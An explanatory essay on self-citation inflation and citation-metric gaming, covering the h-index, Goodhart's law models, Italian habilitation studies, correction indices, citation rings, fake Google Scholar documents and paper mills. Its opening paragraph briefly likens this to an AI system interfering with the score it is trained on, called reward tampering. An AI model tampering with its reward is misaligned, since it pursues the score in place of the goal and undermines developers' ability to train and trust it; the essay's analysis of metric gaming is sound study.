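# Self-citation inflation as an example of agents gaming the metrics that judge them

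## How self-citation raises the h-index

Self-citation inflation means raising one's citation statistics by citing one's own earlier papers more often than the work requires. Universities and funders judge researchers partly by these statistics, and researchers supply some of the data themselves whenever they write a reference list. An AI system is in a similar position when it can interfere with the score its developers train it to increase. AI researchers call such interference reward tampering.

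The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone with an h-index of 5 has five papers with at least five citations each, but does not have six papers with at least six. Hirsch wanted to avoid the faults of two simpler measures. A count of papers doesn't show whether anybody found them useful, and one popular paper can account for nearly all of a researcher's citations. Hirsch suggested that physicists at major American research universities might typically have an h-index of about 12 at tenure and about 18 at promotion to full professor, so a difference of a point or two could matter to a career.

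The h-index is a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe the substitution as happening in stages. Being a good scientist is extremely hard to quantify, so assessors use the impact of the scientist's work instead. Impact is also hard to measure, so they use citation counts and rankings.

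The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975 with monetary policy in mind. He observed that statistical regularities tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities, so the popular version of the law was about academic assessment from the start.

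### What counts as a self-citation

Two definitions of self-citation are in use. Under the broader one, a citation is a self-citation if the citing and cited papers share at least one author. Ferrara and Romero (2012), in *Scientific impact evaluation and the effect of self-citations*, write this as A[P] ∩ A[Q] ≠ ∅, where A[P] and A[Q] are the author sets of the citing and cited papers. Under the narrower definition, the person being evaluated must be an author of both papers. Suppose Rossi and Chen write a paper together, and Chen alone later cites it. This is a self-citation for both of them under the broader definition, but only for Chen under the narrower one.

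The self-citation rate depends heavily on which definition is used. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, cite a 2007 study by Fowler and Aksnes of more than half a million citations to articles by Norwegian scientists. Self-citations made up 21% of the total on the broader definition and 11% on the narrower. The gap can be far wider for individuals. Abramo and colleagues examined an Italian researcher whose self-citation rate for one year was 92% in data published with a ranking of top-cited scientists, which used the broader definition. When they checked by hand, the researcher's own self-citations came to less than 25%. A much more prolific colleague had co-written 97% of the researcher's papers, so the researcher had in effect "imported" that colleague's self-citations.

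Abramo and colleagues prefer the narrower definition for this reason. They suspect that most studies use the broader one because it is easier to apply. A computer need only compare two lists of authors, whereas the narrower definition requires telling apart people who publish under the same name. One advantage of the broader definition is that it captures favours between co-authors. Neither definition captures citations within a group of authors who agree to cite one another but never write together.

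On either definition, much self-citation is proper. Researchers often work on connected problems for years, and a paper that builds on an earlier one ought to cite it, whoever wrote it. Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023), in *Quantitative research assessment*, argue that leaving out such references can be unethical, because readers may think the work is entirely new or miss that it repeats old material. Ferrara and Romero add that in a fashionable field a small core of authors may have written most of the papers worth citing.

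There is some evidence that self-citation follows subject matter. Azoulay and Lynn (2020), in *Self-Citation, Cumulative Advantage, and Gender Inequality in Science*, examined about 6.5 million references in articles by 3,667 life scientists who had won prestigious postdoctoral fellowships. About 9.5% of the references were to the scientist's own work. A cited paper closely related in content to the citing one was about 14 percentage points more likely to be the scientist's own than an unrelated paper was. This is consistent with authors mostly citing themselves where it is relevant, but it does not rule out padding, since an author can pad a reference list with related papers too. Measuring inflation would require knowing how much self-citation the work called for, which nobody observes directly.

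### A worked example

A researcher whose ten papers have 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 5, because seven papers have at least five citations but only four have at least six. If the researcher then publishes an article that cites the fifth and sixth papers, each goes from five citations to six. Six papers now have at least six citations, so the h-index rises to 6.

To reach h = 7, the researcher needs seven papers with at least seven citations each. The top three already qualify. The fourth needs one more citation, and the fifth, sixth and seventh need two each, for a total of seven. A new article can add only one citation to each paper, so the researcher needs two new articles, one that cites all four papers and another that cites the last three again. Total citations rise by about 12%, from 57 to 64, while h rises by 40%, from 5 to 7. If all seven self-citations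 had gone to the most-cited paper, its count would have risen from 12 to 19 and h would have stayed at 5.

A researcher has an h-index of at least k when each of their k most-cited papers has at least k citations. Each of those papers with fewer than k falls short by k minus its current count. The sum of these shortfalls is the number of self-citations needed to reach k, and the largest shortfall is the number of new articles needed to supply them.

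| Target h | Self-citations needed | New articles needed | Total citations | Total citations ÷ h² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (start) | 0 | 0 | 57 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 59 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 64 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 73 | 1.14 |

The number of self-citations needed grows quickly with each additional point, because every paper needs more citations to count towards the h-index and the next paper to be included starts with fewer. One person acting alone can therefore raise their h-index by a point or two fairly easily, but raising it much further is hard.

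The last column shows the ratio of total citations to h², which Ioannidis and Maniadis recommend as a warning sign. They regard h as easier to game than total citations because a self-citer can target papers just below the threshold. This raises h without adding much to the total, so the ratio drops. It averages about 4 and cannot fall below 1, because h papers with at least h citations each already account for h² citations. In the example, it falls from 2.28 to 1.31 as h rises from 5 to 7. If h had instead risen with the square root of total citations, as it tends to in ordinary growth, 12% more citations would have taken h from 5 to about 5.3 and left the ratio unchanged.

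The ratio needs careful interpretation, though. In the example, the researcher's ratio was well below 4 before any strategic self-citation, because the citations were spread evenly and no paper was highly cited. The ratio also doesn't detect self-citation as such, since the seven self-citations to the top paper would have raised it to 2.56.

Even when no one is gaming the h-index, self-citations tend to go to less-cited papers. Mrowinski, Buczek and Fronczak (2025), in *Exploring the dynamics of self-citations and their role in shaping scientific impact*, reconstructed citation histories from a database of about 4 million articles, mostly in computer science. They estimated that about 73% of citations from others, but only about 18% of self-citations, follow a "rich get richer" rule, under which a paper attracts new citations in proportion to those it already has. Outside citations therefore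 tend to go to papers already well above the h threshold, where they don't raise h, while self-citations are spread more evenly over the rest. Some self-citations will go to papers near the threshold without any plan by the author. A pattern that looks like targeting may be partly the normal habit of citing one's recent and still little-known work.

### Whether self-citations bring in citations from others

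So far each self-citation has counted once, but it might also attract citations from others if readers of the new article follow the reference to the old one and later cite it. Fowler and Aksnes tested this on their Norwegian data. Abramo and colleagues quote their estimate that each additional self-citation is associated with about one additional citation from others after one year and about three after five years. According to *On Self-Citation*, a Scientific American blog summary of the study, the figure after ten years is 3.65, and the effect turns negative only for authors who cite themselves some 40 to 50 times a year. If the relationship were causal, the seven self-citations in the example would bring in about 21 more citations from other people within five years.

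There is good reason to doubt that self-citations attract outside citations. A researcher who finds a fruitful topic will write several follow-up papers, each citing the last, and other people will cite the work because the topic is fruitful. Self-citations and outside citations then rise together even if no reader ever follows a self-citation. Fowler and Aksnes controlled for many differences between authors, but citation databases don't record how promising a line of research is.

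Azoulay and Lynn found the opposite relationship. Among their life scientists, those who gave a larger share of their references to their own work later received slightly fewer citations from others, given the number of papers they had published. The association was about twice as strong when they compared the same scientist across different years, though still modest. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the Norwegian study counted self-citations, while Azoulay and Lynn measured their share of all references. The samples also differed, since Azoulay and Lynn studied prize-winning American postdoctoral fellows rather than Norwegian scientists in general. But the two results show how much depends on the measure and the controls. Azoulay and Lynn warn that their own estimates are "conditional correlations, not causal effects", because they had nothing that shifted self-citation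 for reasons unrelated to the scientist's work.

A simulation by Mrowinski and colleagues shows one way self-citations could raise the h-index indirectly. They took the citation histories of about 15,000 scientists who had published in *Nature* in 2019 and redistributed the citations among each scientist's papers. Citations from others followed the "rich get richer" rule, favoring papers that already had more citations, while self-citations were assigned at random. One run left self-citations out. The other included them but subtracted them at the end, so that h counted only outside citations in both runs. On average h was higher in the second run, in extreme cases by nearly 50%, because self-citations had raised the counts of neglected papers enough to attract some outside citations.

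The simulation shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in practice. It assumes that every outside citation follows the rule, which Mrowinski and colleagues themselves call extreme. This assumption favours the result because, under a strict version of the rule, a paper with no citations never gets one from outside, so a single self-citation can determine whether it ever gets any.

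### A simple model of Goodhart's law

The worked example concerns one person's score. An assessor who relies on the h-index is more concerned with what happens across a whole pool of candidates, and here the model of El-Mhamdi and Hoang is useful. It consists of one equation:

M = G + ξ

M is the score, G is the goal, and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them. For a researcher, M might be a citation measure and G the real merit of the work. The discrepancy is everything else that moves the measure, such as luck, the citation habits of the field and self-citation. Across the whole pool, M and G may correlate strongly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask what happens to the correlation among the top scorers as the assessor becomes more selective. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero, which makes pushing the score higher useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes pushing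 the score higher harmful.

Which of these occurs depends on how common extreme values of merit and of the discrepancy are. A very high score requires great merit, a great discrepancy, or both. Suppose merit has a ceiling while the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Then nearly all the very highest scores will come from enormous discrepancies, because merit alone cannot produce scores that high.

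El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several combinations, assuming in most of them that the discrepancy is independent of the goal:

- If both follow bell curves, the correlation among top scorers does go to zero, but so slowly that the score remains useful in practice.
- If merit has a ceiling and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, which is thicker than a bell curve's, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain cut-off. Further selection neither helps nor hurts.
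- If merit has a ceiling and the discrepancy follows a power law, which has a heavier tail still, the correlation turns negative. As selection tightens, the average merit of those selected first rises and then falls back to that of the unselected pool.
- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail decides. The score is an excellent guide at the top when merit has the heavier tail, and a harmful one when the discrepancy's tail is much heavier.

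The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. When a value exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is proportional to the threshold. Suppose merit runs from 0 to 1, the bar is a score of 10, and the density of the discrepancy falls off with the power 3.5. Candidates of merit 1 need a discrepancy of at least 9 to clear the bar, and those who clear it score 16 on average. Candidates of merit 0 need at least 10, so fewer of them clear the bar, but those who do average about 16.7.

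A strong overall correlation between a metric and merit does not guarantee that selecting the top scorers is beneficial. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, in unfavourable cases, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates can be counter-productive with a correlation of 0.9 across the pool, and selecting fewer than about 14% can be with a correlation of 0.99. When merit has a long tail, the harm begins only at much stricter selection, if at all. The theorems do not establish which case fits the h-index. In the worked example, each further point of h takes more self-citations, which gives some reason to think that self-citation produces fewer extreme values in h than in a raw citation count, where every self-citation adds one.

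The assumption of independence is harder to accept for self-citation, because it means that strong and weak researchers are equally likely to have an error in their favor. Mrowinski and colleagues found that authors with few citations relative to their number of papers tend to have a larger share of self-citations. This is partly arithmetic, since a given number of self-citations is a larger share of a smaller total, but it at least suggests that the discrepancy matters more in weaker records.

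*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent and works through two cases. In one, both follow bell curves and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, selecting for higher scores raises the expected goal without limit, an outcome the paper calls benign. The correlation between score and goal among the highest scores still fades to zero.

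In the other case, the goal has a light tail, the discrepancy has a heavy one, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for a high score then drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Unexpectedly, this happens faster when the discrepancy's tail is somewhat lighter, so tail thickness isn't all that matters when the two quantities depend on each other. This single constructed example shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs.

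Both papers treat the discrepancy as something that happens to the candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversarial behaviour, or deliberate manipulation of the score, to later work. Researchers who choose which of their own papers to cite have some control over ξ, so its distribution depends on how many researchers use that control and how much they use it.

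## Whether researchers cite themselves more when careers depend on it

### How common self-citation is

Researchers' use of this control is hard to observe, but their overall rate of self-citation is easy to count. *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) reports it for the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists, ranked on a composite of six citation measures. It uses the broader definition of self-citation and gives the rate as a share of all the citations each scientist received from 1996 to 2017. The median was 12.7%, and half of the scientists fell between 8.6% and 17.7%, but 1,085 were above 40% and the highest figure was 93.8%. For citations received in 2017 alone, the median was 9.2%, possibly because citations in a single recent year include more references to old papers, and researchers tend to cite their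 own recent work.

Researchers in general probably have higher self-citation shares than this, because scientists get onto the list by attracting many citations from other people, which lowers their self-citation share. In the Norwegian data, which were not limited to top-cited scientists, the share was 21% by the same definition.

A high share of self-citations may reflect a specialized subject or a prolific co-author rather than an intent to game the metric. Ioannidis and colleagues recommend examining extreme cases one at a time.

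A later edition of the database lets researchers compare self-citation with retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, found that 7,083 of about 217,000 top-cited scientists (3.3%) had at least one retracted paper. Their median self-citation share was 12.9%, against 11.7% for the rest. With so many scientists, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small and the two groups largely overlap. The scientists with retractions had also published far more, with a median of 270 items against 160, so they had more papers to cite and more that could be retracted. Ioannidis and colleagues caution that a retraction isn't always a sign of misconduct, since some researchers withdraw papers to correct honest errors. The newest edition,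 Ioannidis (2026), *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"*, extends the figures for individual scientists to the end of 2025.

### The Italian habilitation

Finding out whether incentives change behaviour requires comparing researchers before and after citations become more valuable to them, which figures like these do not do. A reform in Italy made that comparison possible.

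Critics had long accused Italian universities of favouritism and nepotism in appointments. In 2010 the government responded by requiring anyone seeking promotion to associate or full professor to first obtain a national qualification, the habilitation. In the sciences, medicine and engineering, candidates normally had to pass thresholds on two of three indicators: journal articles, citations, and a version of the h-index. The national evaluation agency set each threshold at the median for people already holding the rank, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half of the existing full professors on two indicators. A committee then made the final decision.

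Two of the three indicators depended on citations, so a candidate who had to pass two thresholds had to pass at least one based on citations. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) point out in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* that the agency counted self-citations. Candidates could therefore improve their scores by citing themselves.

The reform works as a natural experiment because the new rules came from outside, at a known time, and mattered much more to some researchers than to others. In most of the humanities and social sciences, the thresholds counted publications, not citations, and professors already at the top rank had no promotion left to seek. The main studies all found that self-citation rose after the reform, but they differ widely on how much it rose and how confidently the rise can be attributed to the thresholds.

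### Fields with and without citation thresholds

Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. Genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering had citation thresholds. Applied economics did not, and served as the comparison. Self-citation showed no significant increase in applied economics but grew strongly in the other three fields, especially among assistant and associate professors. In a shorter account of the study, *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, the same authors give these increases:

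| Field | Rank | Increase | Extra self-citations per article | Implied starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial engineering | Assistant professor | 179% | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Managerial engineering | Associate professor | 91% | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Managerial engineering | Full professor | 43% | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Psychiatry | Assistant professor | 73% | 1.88 | 2.6 |
| Psychiatry | Associate professor | 61% | 1.24 | 2.0 |
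| Genetics | Assistant professor | 33% | 0.75 | 2.3 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Assistant professors in managerial engineering had the largest percentage increase, nearly tripling their self-citations between 2011 and 2014, but they started from about one for every two articles. Assistant professors in psychiatry added more than twice as many self-citations per article.

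In all three fields, self-citation grew more among the less-cited scientists, as one would expect if the response was strategic. A few extra citations can decide the outcome for a scientist near the threshold but don't help one far above it.

The case against the thresholds relies heavily on applied economics, a single field that may have developed differently for other reasons. Abramo and colleagues also object that three fields are too few to support general conclusions when Italy has 109 with citation thresholds. They describe a broader study in which Scarpa, Bianco and Tagliafico examined 7,151 engineering professors and saw a conspicuous rise in self-citation after the reform. That study did not account for other causes, such as professors having more papers to cite as their careers advanced.

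### Italy and other countries

Counts of self-citations miss citation rings, in which authors agree to cite one another. Baccini and colleagues tried to capture both practices by looking at whole countries. They count a citation as a country self-citation if the citing and cited papers have at least one author country in common. They then define a country's "inwardness" as

inwardness = 100 × country self-citations ÷ all citations received

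They compared Italy with the other members of the G10, a group of eleven wealthy countries despite its name. From 2000 to 2008 Italian inwardness rose by 1.82 percentage points, not far from the group's mean of 1.24. From 2008 to 2016 it rose by 8.29 points, against a mean of 3.98, or about 3.55 without Italy. Germany had the next largest rise, at 5.47 points. By 2016 Italy's inwardness had reached 30.7%, the highest of the European countries in the group.

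The acceleration began around 2010, but the ministry did not publish the detailed criteria until 2012. Baccini and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that inwardness for a given year describes papers published in that year, which go on collecting citations long afterwards. A researcher who began adding self-citations in 2012 would therefore raise the figures for papers from 2009 and 2010. This explanation is reasonable, but it also makes the date of the acceleration only weak evidence of when behaviour changed.

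Abramo and colleagues criticize the inwardness measure itself, because more international collaboration can raise it without any change in how people cite. If an Italian and an American write a paper together, every later citation of it from any American paper counts towards Italian inwardness. Baccini and colleagues had anticipated this problem and found no unusual growth in Italy's international collaboration, which was the lowest among the European countries in most years. This answers the objection fairly well, although they compared trends on a graph and did not estimate the effect statistically.

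Inwardness is a ratio, so it can also rise because citations from other countries fall. If country self-citations drop from 20 to 19 while total citations drop from 100 to 80, inwardness rises from 20% to nearly 24%. It also tends to be higher in countries that publish more, so fast growth in Italian output could have contributed to Italy's increase.

A more serious doubt is that the habilitation used citation thresholds only in the sciences, yet Italy had the largest rise in inwardness in 23 of 27 subject areas, including economics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities. Baccini and colleagues acknowledge that the citation database covers the last two poorly. Italy had also begun a separate national research assessment in 2011 that graded many articles partly by citations, so pressure to be cited may have reached beyond the habilitation. Even so, the rise in fields without thresholds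 suggests that the thresholds were not the only cause, and it seems hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant increase in applied economics.

Another possible explanation is specialization. If Italian researchers had moved into narrower topics, each would have had fewer relevant papers to cite, and a larger share of those would have been their own. Baccini and colleagues concede that they have no evidence directly refuting this, but they consider it implausible because researchers in most fields would have had to narrow their interests at about the same time, only in Italy, just as the rules changed. The thresholds may also have encouraged specialization, since staying with one topic makes it easier to accumulate citations. Specialization would then be part of the response to the incentive.

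D'Antuono and Ciavarella compared Italians with other nationalities in the database of 100,000 top-cited scientists and, according to Abramo and colleagues, found no significant self-citation problem in this elite. This does not contradict the other findings, because scientists in the database would usually clear a threshold set at the median for Italian professors and so had little reason to cite themselves more. Seeber and colleagues found the strongest growth in self-citation among less-cited scientists, who are largely absent from the database.

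### Professors with more and less to gain

Abramo and colleagues conducted the largest study of individuals, following 15,037 professors in fields with citation thresholds. They compared 2008–2012 with 2013–2017, reasoning that an article written in response to the 2012 criteria could hardly have appeared before 2013. They used the narrower definition of self-citation.

Before any adjustment, the average professor's rate rose by 20.9%, from 1.20 to 1.45 self-citations per paper. Some increase was to be expected even without a reform, because the same people were five years further into their careers and had more papers to cite. The number of citable papers had by far the largest influence in the statistical model. Moving from the bottom quarter of professors to the top quarter on this count multiplied the expected self-citation rate by about 2.6. After the model controlled for this and for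 the number of co-authors, range of subjects, field, rank, region, gender and other factors, the increase was 9.5%.

From an average of 1.74 self-citations per paper across the study, a 9.5% increase adds about one for every six papers. A professor who published four papers a year would gain three or four extra self-citations over five years. In the earlier worked example, two well-placed self-citations raised h by one, so even this small increase could help a candidate just below a threshold.

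As the specialization argument predicts, professors who published across fewer subject categories cited themselves more, but the increase after 2012 remained after controlling for this. The number of categories is an imperfect measure of specialization, since a researcher can narrow their work considerably within a single category.

If the habilitation caused the increase, it should have been largest among the people with most to gain. Abramo and colleagues divided the professors by rank and by their result in the first round of the habilitation:

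| Group in 2012 | What citations could still bring | Self-citation rate in 2008–2012, compared with full professors | Increase after 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors without habilitation | Habilitation and promotion | 11.6% lower | 15.0% |
| Full professors | A seat on a habilitation committee | – | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors with habilitation | A second habilitation, for full professor | 13.1% higher | 4.2% |
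| Associate professors with habilitation | Nothing further from the habilitation | 10.1% higher | 3.3% |

The first and last rows fit the incentive explanation well, but the middle two are harder to reconcile with it. Assistant professors who had just qualified for associate professor still had another threshold ahead of them, yet their increase was less than half that of full professors, who had no promotion to seek. Full professors had some incentive, because they had to pass all three thresholds to sit on a habilitation committee. But a committee seat would not obviously matter more than a promotion, and the study did not measure how many full professors wanted a seat.

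Self-citation may also have been rising for reasons unrelated to the habilitation. The study has no comparison group from outside Italy or from Italian fields without citation thresholds. A change in journals' referencing practices or in the database's coverage could have raised everyone's rate. When Abramo and colleagues estimated each year separately, they found a notable jump in 2013, as the incentive explanation predicts, but anything else that changed that year could have produced the same jump.

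Comparing the groups removes influences that affected all of them equally. Professors without habilitation increased their rate by about 11% more than associate professors who had already qualified for the top rank (1.150 ÷ 1.033), and by about 5% more than full professors (1.150 ÷ 1.099). These differences are better evidence of a response to the thresholds than the overall 9.5% increase, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group.

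Selection may also explain part of the larger difference. The first round rewarded people with many citations, including self-citations, so those who passed will have included some whose self-citation happened to be unusually high in the years before. Their rates would tend to fall back towards normal afterwards, which would limit their later increase whatever their incentives. The table is consistent with this, since before 2013 the professors who later qualified cited themselves about a quarter more than those who did not.

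However, the sample may understate the response of younger researchers. It includes only people who held a post every year from 2001 to 2017, so even the assistant professors had been in their jobs for more than a decade when the habilitation began. It excludes researchers hired after 2001, many of whom would have been seeking their first promotion. This may be one reason Seeber and colleagues found much larger increases, though they also studied far fewer fields.

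Among the 14,259 professors whose before-and-after difference could be calculated, 41.1% did not increase their self-citation rate. This count comes from the unadjusted data, and individual rates vary by chance, so the other 58.9% were not all responding to the reform. Only 22 professors showed an abnormally large increase, which means the average change reflects small changes by many people more than blatant inflation by a few.

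Not every extra self-citation is improper. Researchers who know that an assessor will count their citations may take more care to credit relevant earlier work of their own that they would once have left out. Abramo and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish this from padding. The distinction matters less to someone relying on the metric, because the score rises in both cases without any improvement in the research.

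The agency based its thresholds on the scores of serving professors, so widespread self-citation would also raise the thresholds. If everybody inflated their citations equally, nobody would gain an advantage. But roughly two-fifths of professors don't join in, and they face higher thresholds without having raised their own scores. The habilitation may still have improved appointments overall. In separate work, Abramo and D'Angelo found that promotions of unproductive scholars fell sharply after the reform, which suggests that the indicators were still somewhat useful for selection even as candidates learned to influence them.

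## What happens when self-citations are tracked or excluded

### Subtracting self-citations

The Italian agency counted self-citations towards its thresholds. An assessor can avoid that weakness and still use the h-index by calculating it only from other people's citations. In the earlier worked example, seven self-citations raised a researcher's h from 5 to 7, and excluding them brings it back to 5. Excluding self-citations also removes most of the incentive to add them, though any outside citations they attracted still count.

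Subtracting self-citations also removes an advantage that large teams have without gaming anything. Jaksic, Gayet-Ageron and Perneger (2023), in *In health research publications, the number of authors is strongly associated with...*, followed 88,594 health science articles from 2015 until 2020, using the broader definition of self-citation. On average, self-citations made up 10.6% of the citations to single-author articles and 34.8% of those to articles with 50 or more authors. About a fifth of the articles in the latter group received 30 or more self-citations. A large team has more people with a reason to cite the paper later. Someone who joins many such teams will therefore have a higher h-index than someone who works in small groups, even if outsiders cite them equally.

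Subtracting self-citations treats proper ones as worthless. It can also be harsh on a large team in a very narrow field, because the team may include many of the people who would otherwise have cited the paper as outsiders. Jaksic and colleagues believe the h-index that best reflects useful work lies between the figures with and without self-citations, and recommend reporting both.

### Reporting them separately

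In 2017, Flatt, Blasimme and Vayena proposed a separate measure of self-citation, the s-index, which has the same structure as the h-index. A researcher's s-index is the largest number s such that s of their papers have at least s self-citations each. An assessor who sees both indices can judge how far a researcher's h-index depends on self-citation, without anyone automatically losing credit.

The s-index is rather poor at detecting small amounts of gaming. If the researcher in the worked example had no earlier self-citations, the seven that raised h from 5 to 7 would produce an s-index of only 2. The first two, which went to different papers and raised h from 5 to 6, would produce an s-index of 1. Someone who has spent thirty years on one problem may also have a high s-index for good reasons, so the number means little without a comparison to similar researchers.

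### Flagging outliers by field

Ioannidis and Maniadis supply such a comparison for the self-citation share. They took the 2% most-cited authors in each field and calculated the shares that only 5% and 1% of them exceed. The figures cover citations up to the end of 2021 and use the broader definition. These are some of the fields:

| Field | Top 5% exceed | Top 1% exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 37.71% | 55.97% |
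| Physics and astronomy | 40.60% | 52.69% |
| Engineering | 34.26% | 48.12% |
| Biology | 28.32% | 39.07% |
| Clinical medicine | 22.11% | 29.31% |
| Economics and business | 16.58% | 24.18% |
| All fields | 29.44% | 42.42% |

A single cut-off for self-citation would flag some researchers wrongly and miss others. At the all-fields level of 42.42%, an assessor would flag a physicist with a self-citation share of 45%, which is high for physics but below the top 1%. The assessor would pass a clinical researcher at 40%, which is well above the level that only 1% of top-cited researchers in that field exceed. Age matters too, since young scientists have a median share up to three times that of very senior ones, perhaps because others have had less time to cite their work.

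Even within a field, a high percentile shows only that someone self-cites unusually often. There will always be a top 1%, whether or not anybody is cheating. If self-citation became more common throughout a field, the threshold would rise too, so the method cannot detect inflation that everyone shares.

The broader definition also risks false accusations. The Italian researcher whose true self-citation rate was under 25% was listed at 92% because of a co-author's self-citations. The listed rate exceeds every threshold in the table, and only eight of the 100,000 scientists in the ranking had a higher one. Abramo and colleagues warn that such rankings can expose innocent scientists to "pillory within and beyond the scientific community". Ioannidis and colleagues, who compiled the ranking, had already cautioned against using any cut-off to separate honest researchers from unethical ones.

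### Weighting citations by their source

None of these corrections distinguishes between a citation from an influential paper and one from a paper that nobody reads. Senanayake, Piraveenan and Zomaya (2015), in *The Pagerank-Index*, propose a measure that does. They use PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, to score each paper:

P_i = (1 − α)/N + α Σ P_j/k_j

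P_i is the score of paper i, N is the number of papers, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The sum runs over every paper j that cites paper i, and k_j is the number of references in paper j. Each paper therefore has a small minimum score, (1 − α)/N, and passes a fraction α of its score to the papers it cites, in equal shares. A computer repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. Senanayake and colleagues then divide each paper's score among its authors, giving more to those listed first, and rank the authors by their totals. The pagerank-index is an author's percentile in that ranking.

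If α is 0.85, a common choice, an uncited paper with 20 references adds only about 4% of the minimum score to each paper it cites, so writing throwaway papers to cite oneself achieves very little.

Senanayake and colleagues simulated a field of 25,000 papers and 2,155 authors, 252 of whom also wrote low-quality papers purely to cite their own earlier work. By the end, these 252 had an average h-index 108.64% higher than that of the other authors, but an average pagerank-index only 9.92% higher. Part of this gap arises because the pagerank-index is a percentile and cannot exceed 100. When Senanayake and colleagues converted the h-index to a percentile as well, the self-citing group's advantage was 52.77% on the h-index and 10.22% on the pagerank-index, still a fivefold difference.

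The simulation favors the new index, however, because it confines manipulation to papers that few people would ever cite. Unnecessary self-citations in a good, widely cited paper would carry a lot of weight. Senanayake and colleagues expect the index to resist manipulation by groups whose members cite one another, but they did not simulate this. Members with well-cited papers could presumably give each other a real advantage.

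### Citation rings and coerced citations

Neither subtracting self-citations nor computing the s-index catches a citation ring whose members never write papers together, because their citations to each other count as coming from outsiders. Ioannidis and Maniadis argue that a ring can still leave a statistical trace. Normally, many scientists cite an author, and each accounts for a very small share of the citations. In a ring, a handful of people may account for more than half of an author's citations, or even more than 80%. The members don't have to cite each other equally, because some may get something other than citations in return.

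Checking whether a scientist's citations come from a small group of authors is a poor way to detect coerced citation, in which reviewers, editors or advisers press other scientists to cite them. The people who give in may have no connection with one another, and each may add only one or two references, so the result looks much like ordinary influence. Abramo and colleagues consider coerced citation very difficult to discover and beyond the reach of large-scale citation analysis.

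*Uncovering a "citation ring"* (Fisch, 2026) describes allegations of coerced citation against a computer scientist who had published more than 440 articles in ten years and had over 1,000 co-authors. The economist María de los Ángeles Oviedo García examined information that publishers had released about how the articles were handled, and concluded that members of the alleged ring passed peer-review assignments among themselves and then insisted that the authors under review cite the ring's work. The evidence came from editorial records, which assessors don't normally see, and not from citation counts. The computer scientist categorically denies any coordination or pressure.

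### Fabricated documents

Some manipulation requires no cooperation from real scientists. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) describes a 2012 test in Spain of whether Google Scholar, a free search engine that also calculates citation metrics, would count citations from fake papers. The researchers reported that they invented an author and put six documents under that name on a university website. Each document cited 129 papers by members of the researchers' own group. Google Scholar indexed the documents within about a month.

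The three researchers' own profiles changed as expected from how the h-index is calculated. The least-cited researcher went from 4 citations to 29 and from an h-index of 1 to 4. The other two gained 189 and 435 citations, including any real ones from the same period, but their h-indexes rose by only 2 each. The researchers had not tried to target papers near the h-index threshold.

Google removed the documents two days after Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues publicised their experiment. An earlier test document, which they had not mentioned, stayed in the system for weeks, so Google was probably responding to the publicity. They recommend that Google Scholar display the h-index without self-citations, but acknowledge that this might not have exposed their own scheme, because the citing author was fictional.

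Similar tricks still worked more than a decade later. *Why Citations Are Moribund* (Woelert, 2026) describes how a cat's owner made the same point in 2024 by building the animal a Google Scholar profile with an h-index of 11. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), researchers invented an author, used a language model to write 20 articles under the name, and bought 50 citations from a company that sells them.

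Fake citations also create a new risk of accusing the wrong person, because suspicious citations to a researcher's papers don't prove that the researcher arranged them. The Spanish experiment raised the citation counts of 47 researchers, many of them co-authors outside the group. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a researcher who asked a preprint website to remove a paper because it contained many irrelevant citations to the researcher's work. Two of the people investigating that network accept that someone could use such a scheme to discredit a colleague.

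### Paper mills

Paper mills are companies that produce fraudulent or very poor papers and sell places on the author list. They can also sell citations by inserting references to a customer's work into papers written for other customers. The customer is usually not an author of the citing papers, so excluding self-citations would not remove the purchased citations.

In a 2026 study, the statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues looked for this pattern in 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact cancer journals. Their machine learning model, developed for *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, compares a paper's title and abstract with those of retracted paper-mill products. According to Xu (2026), in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, a Chinese news report on the study, the model flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%. Flagged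 papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest, with the largest gap in the first few years after publication. In two of the journals, 57% of all citations came from flagged papers.

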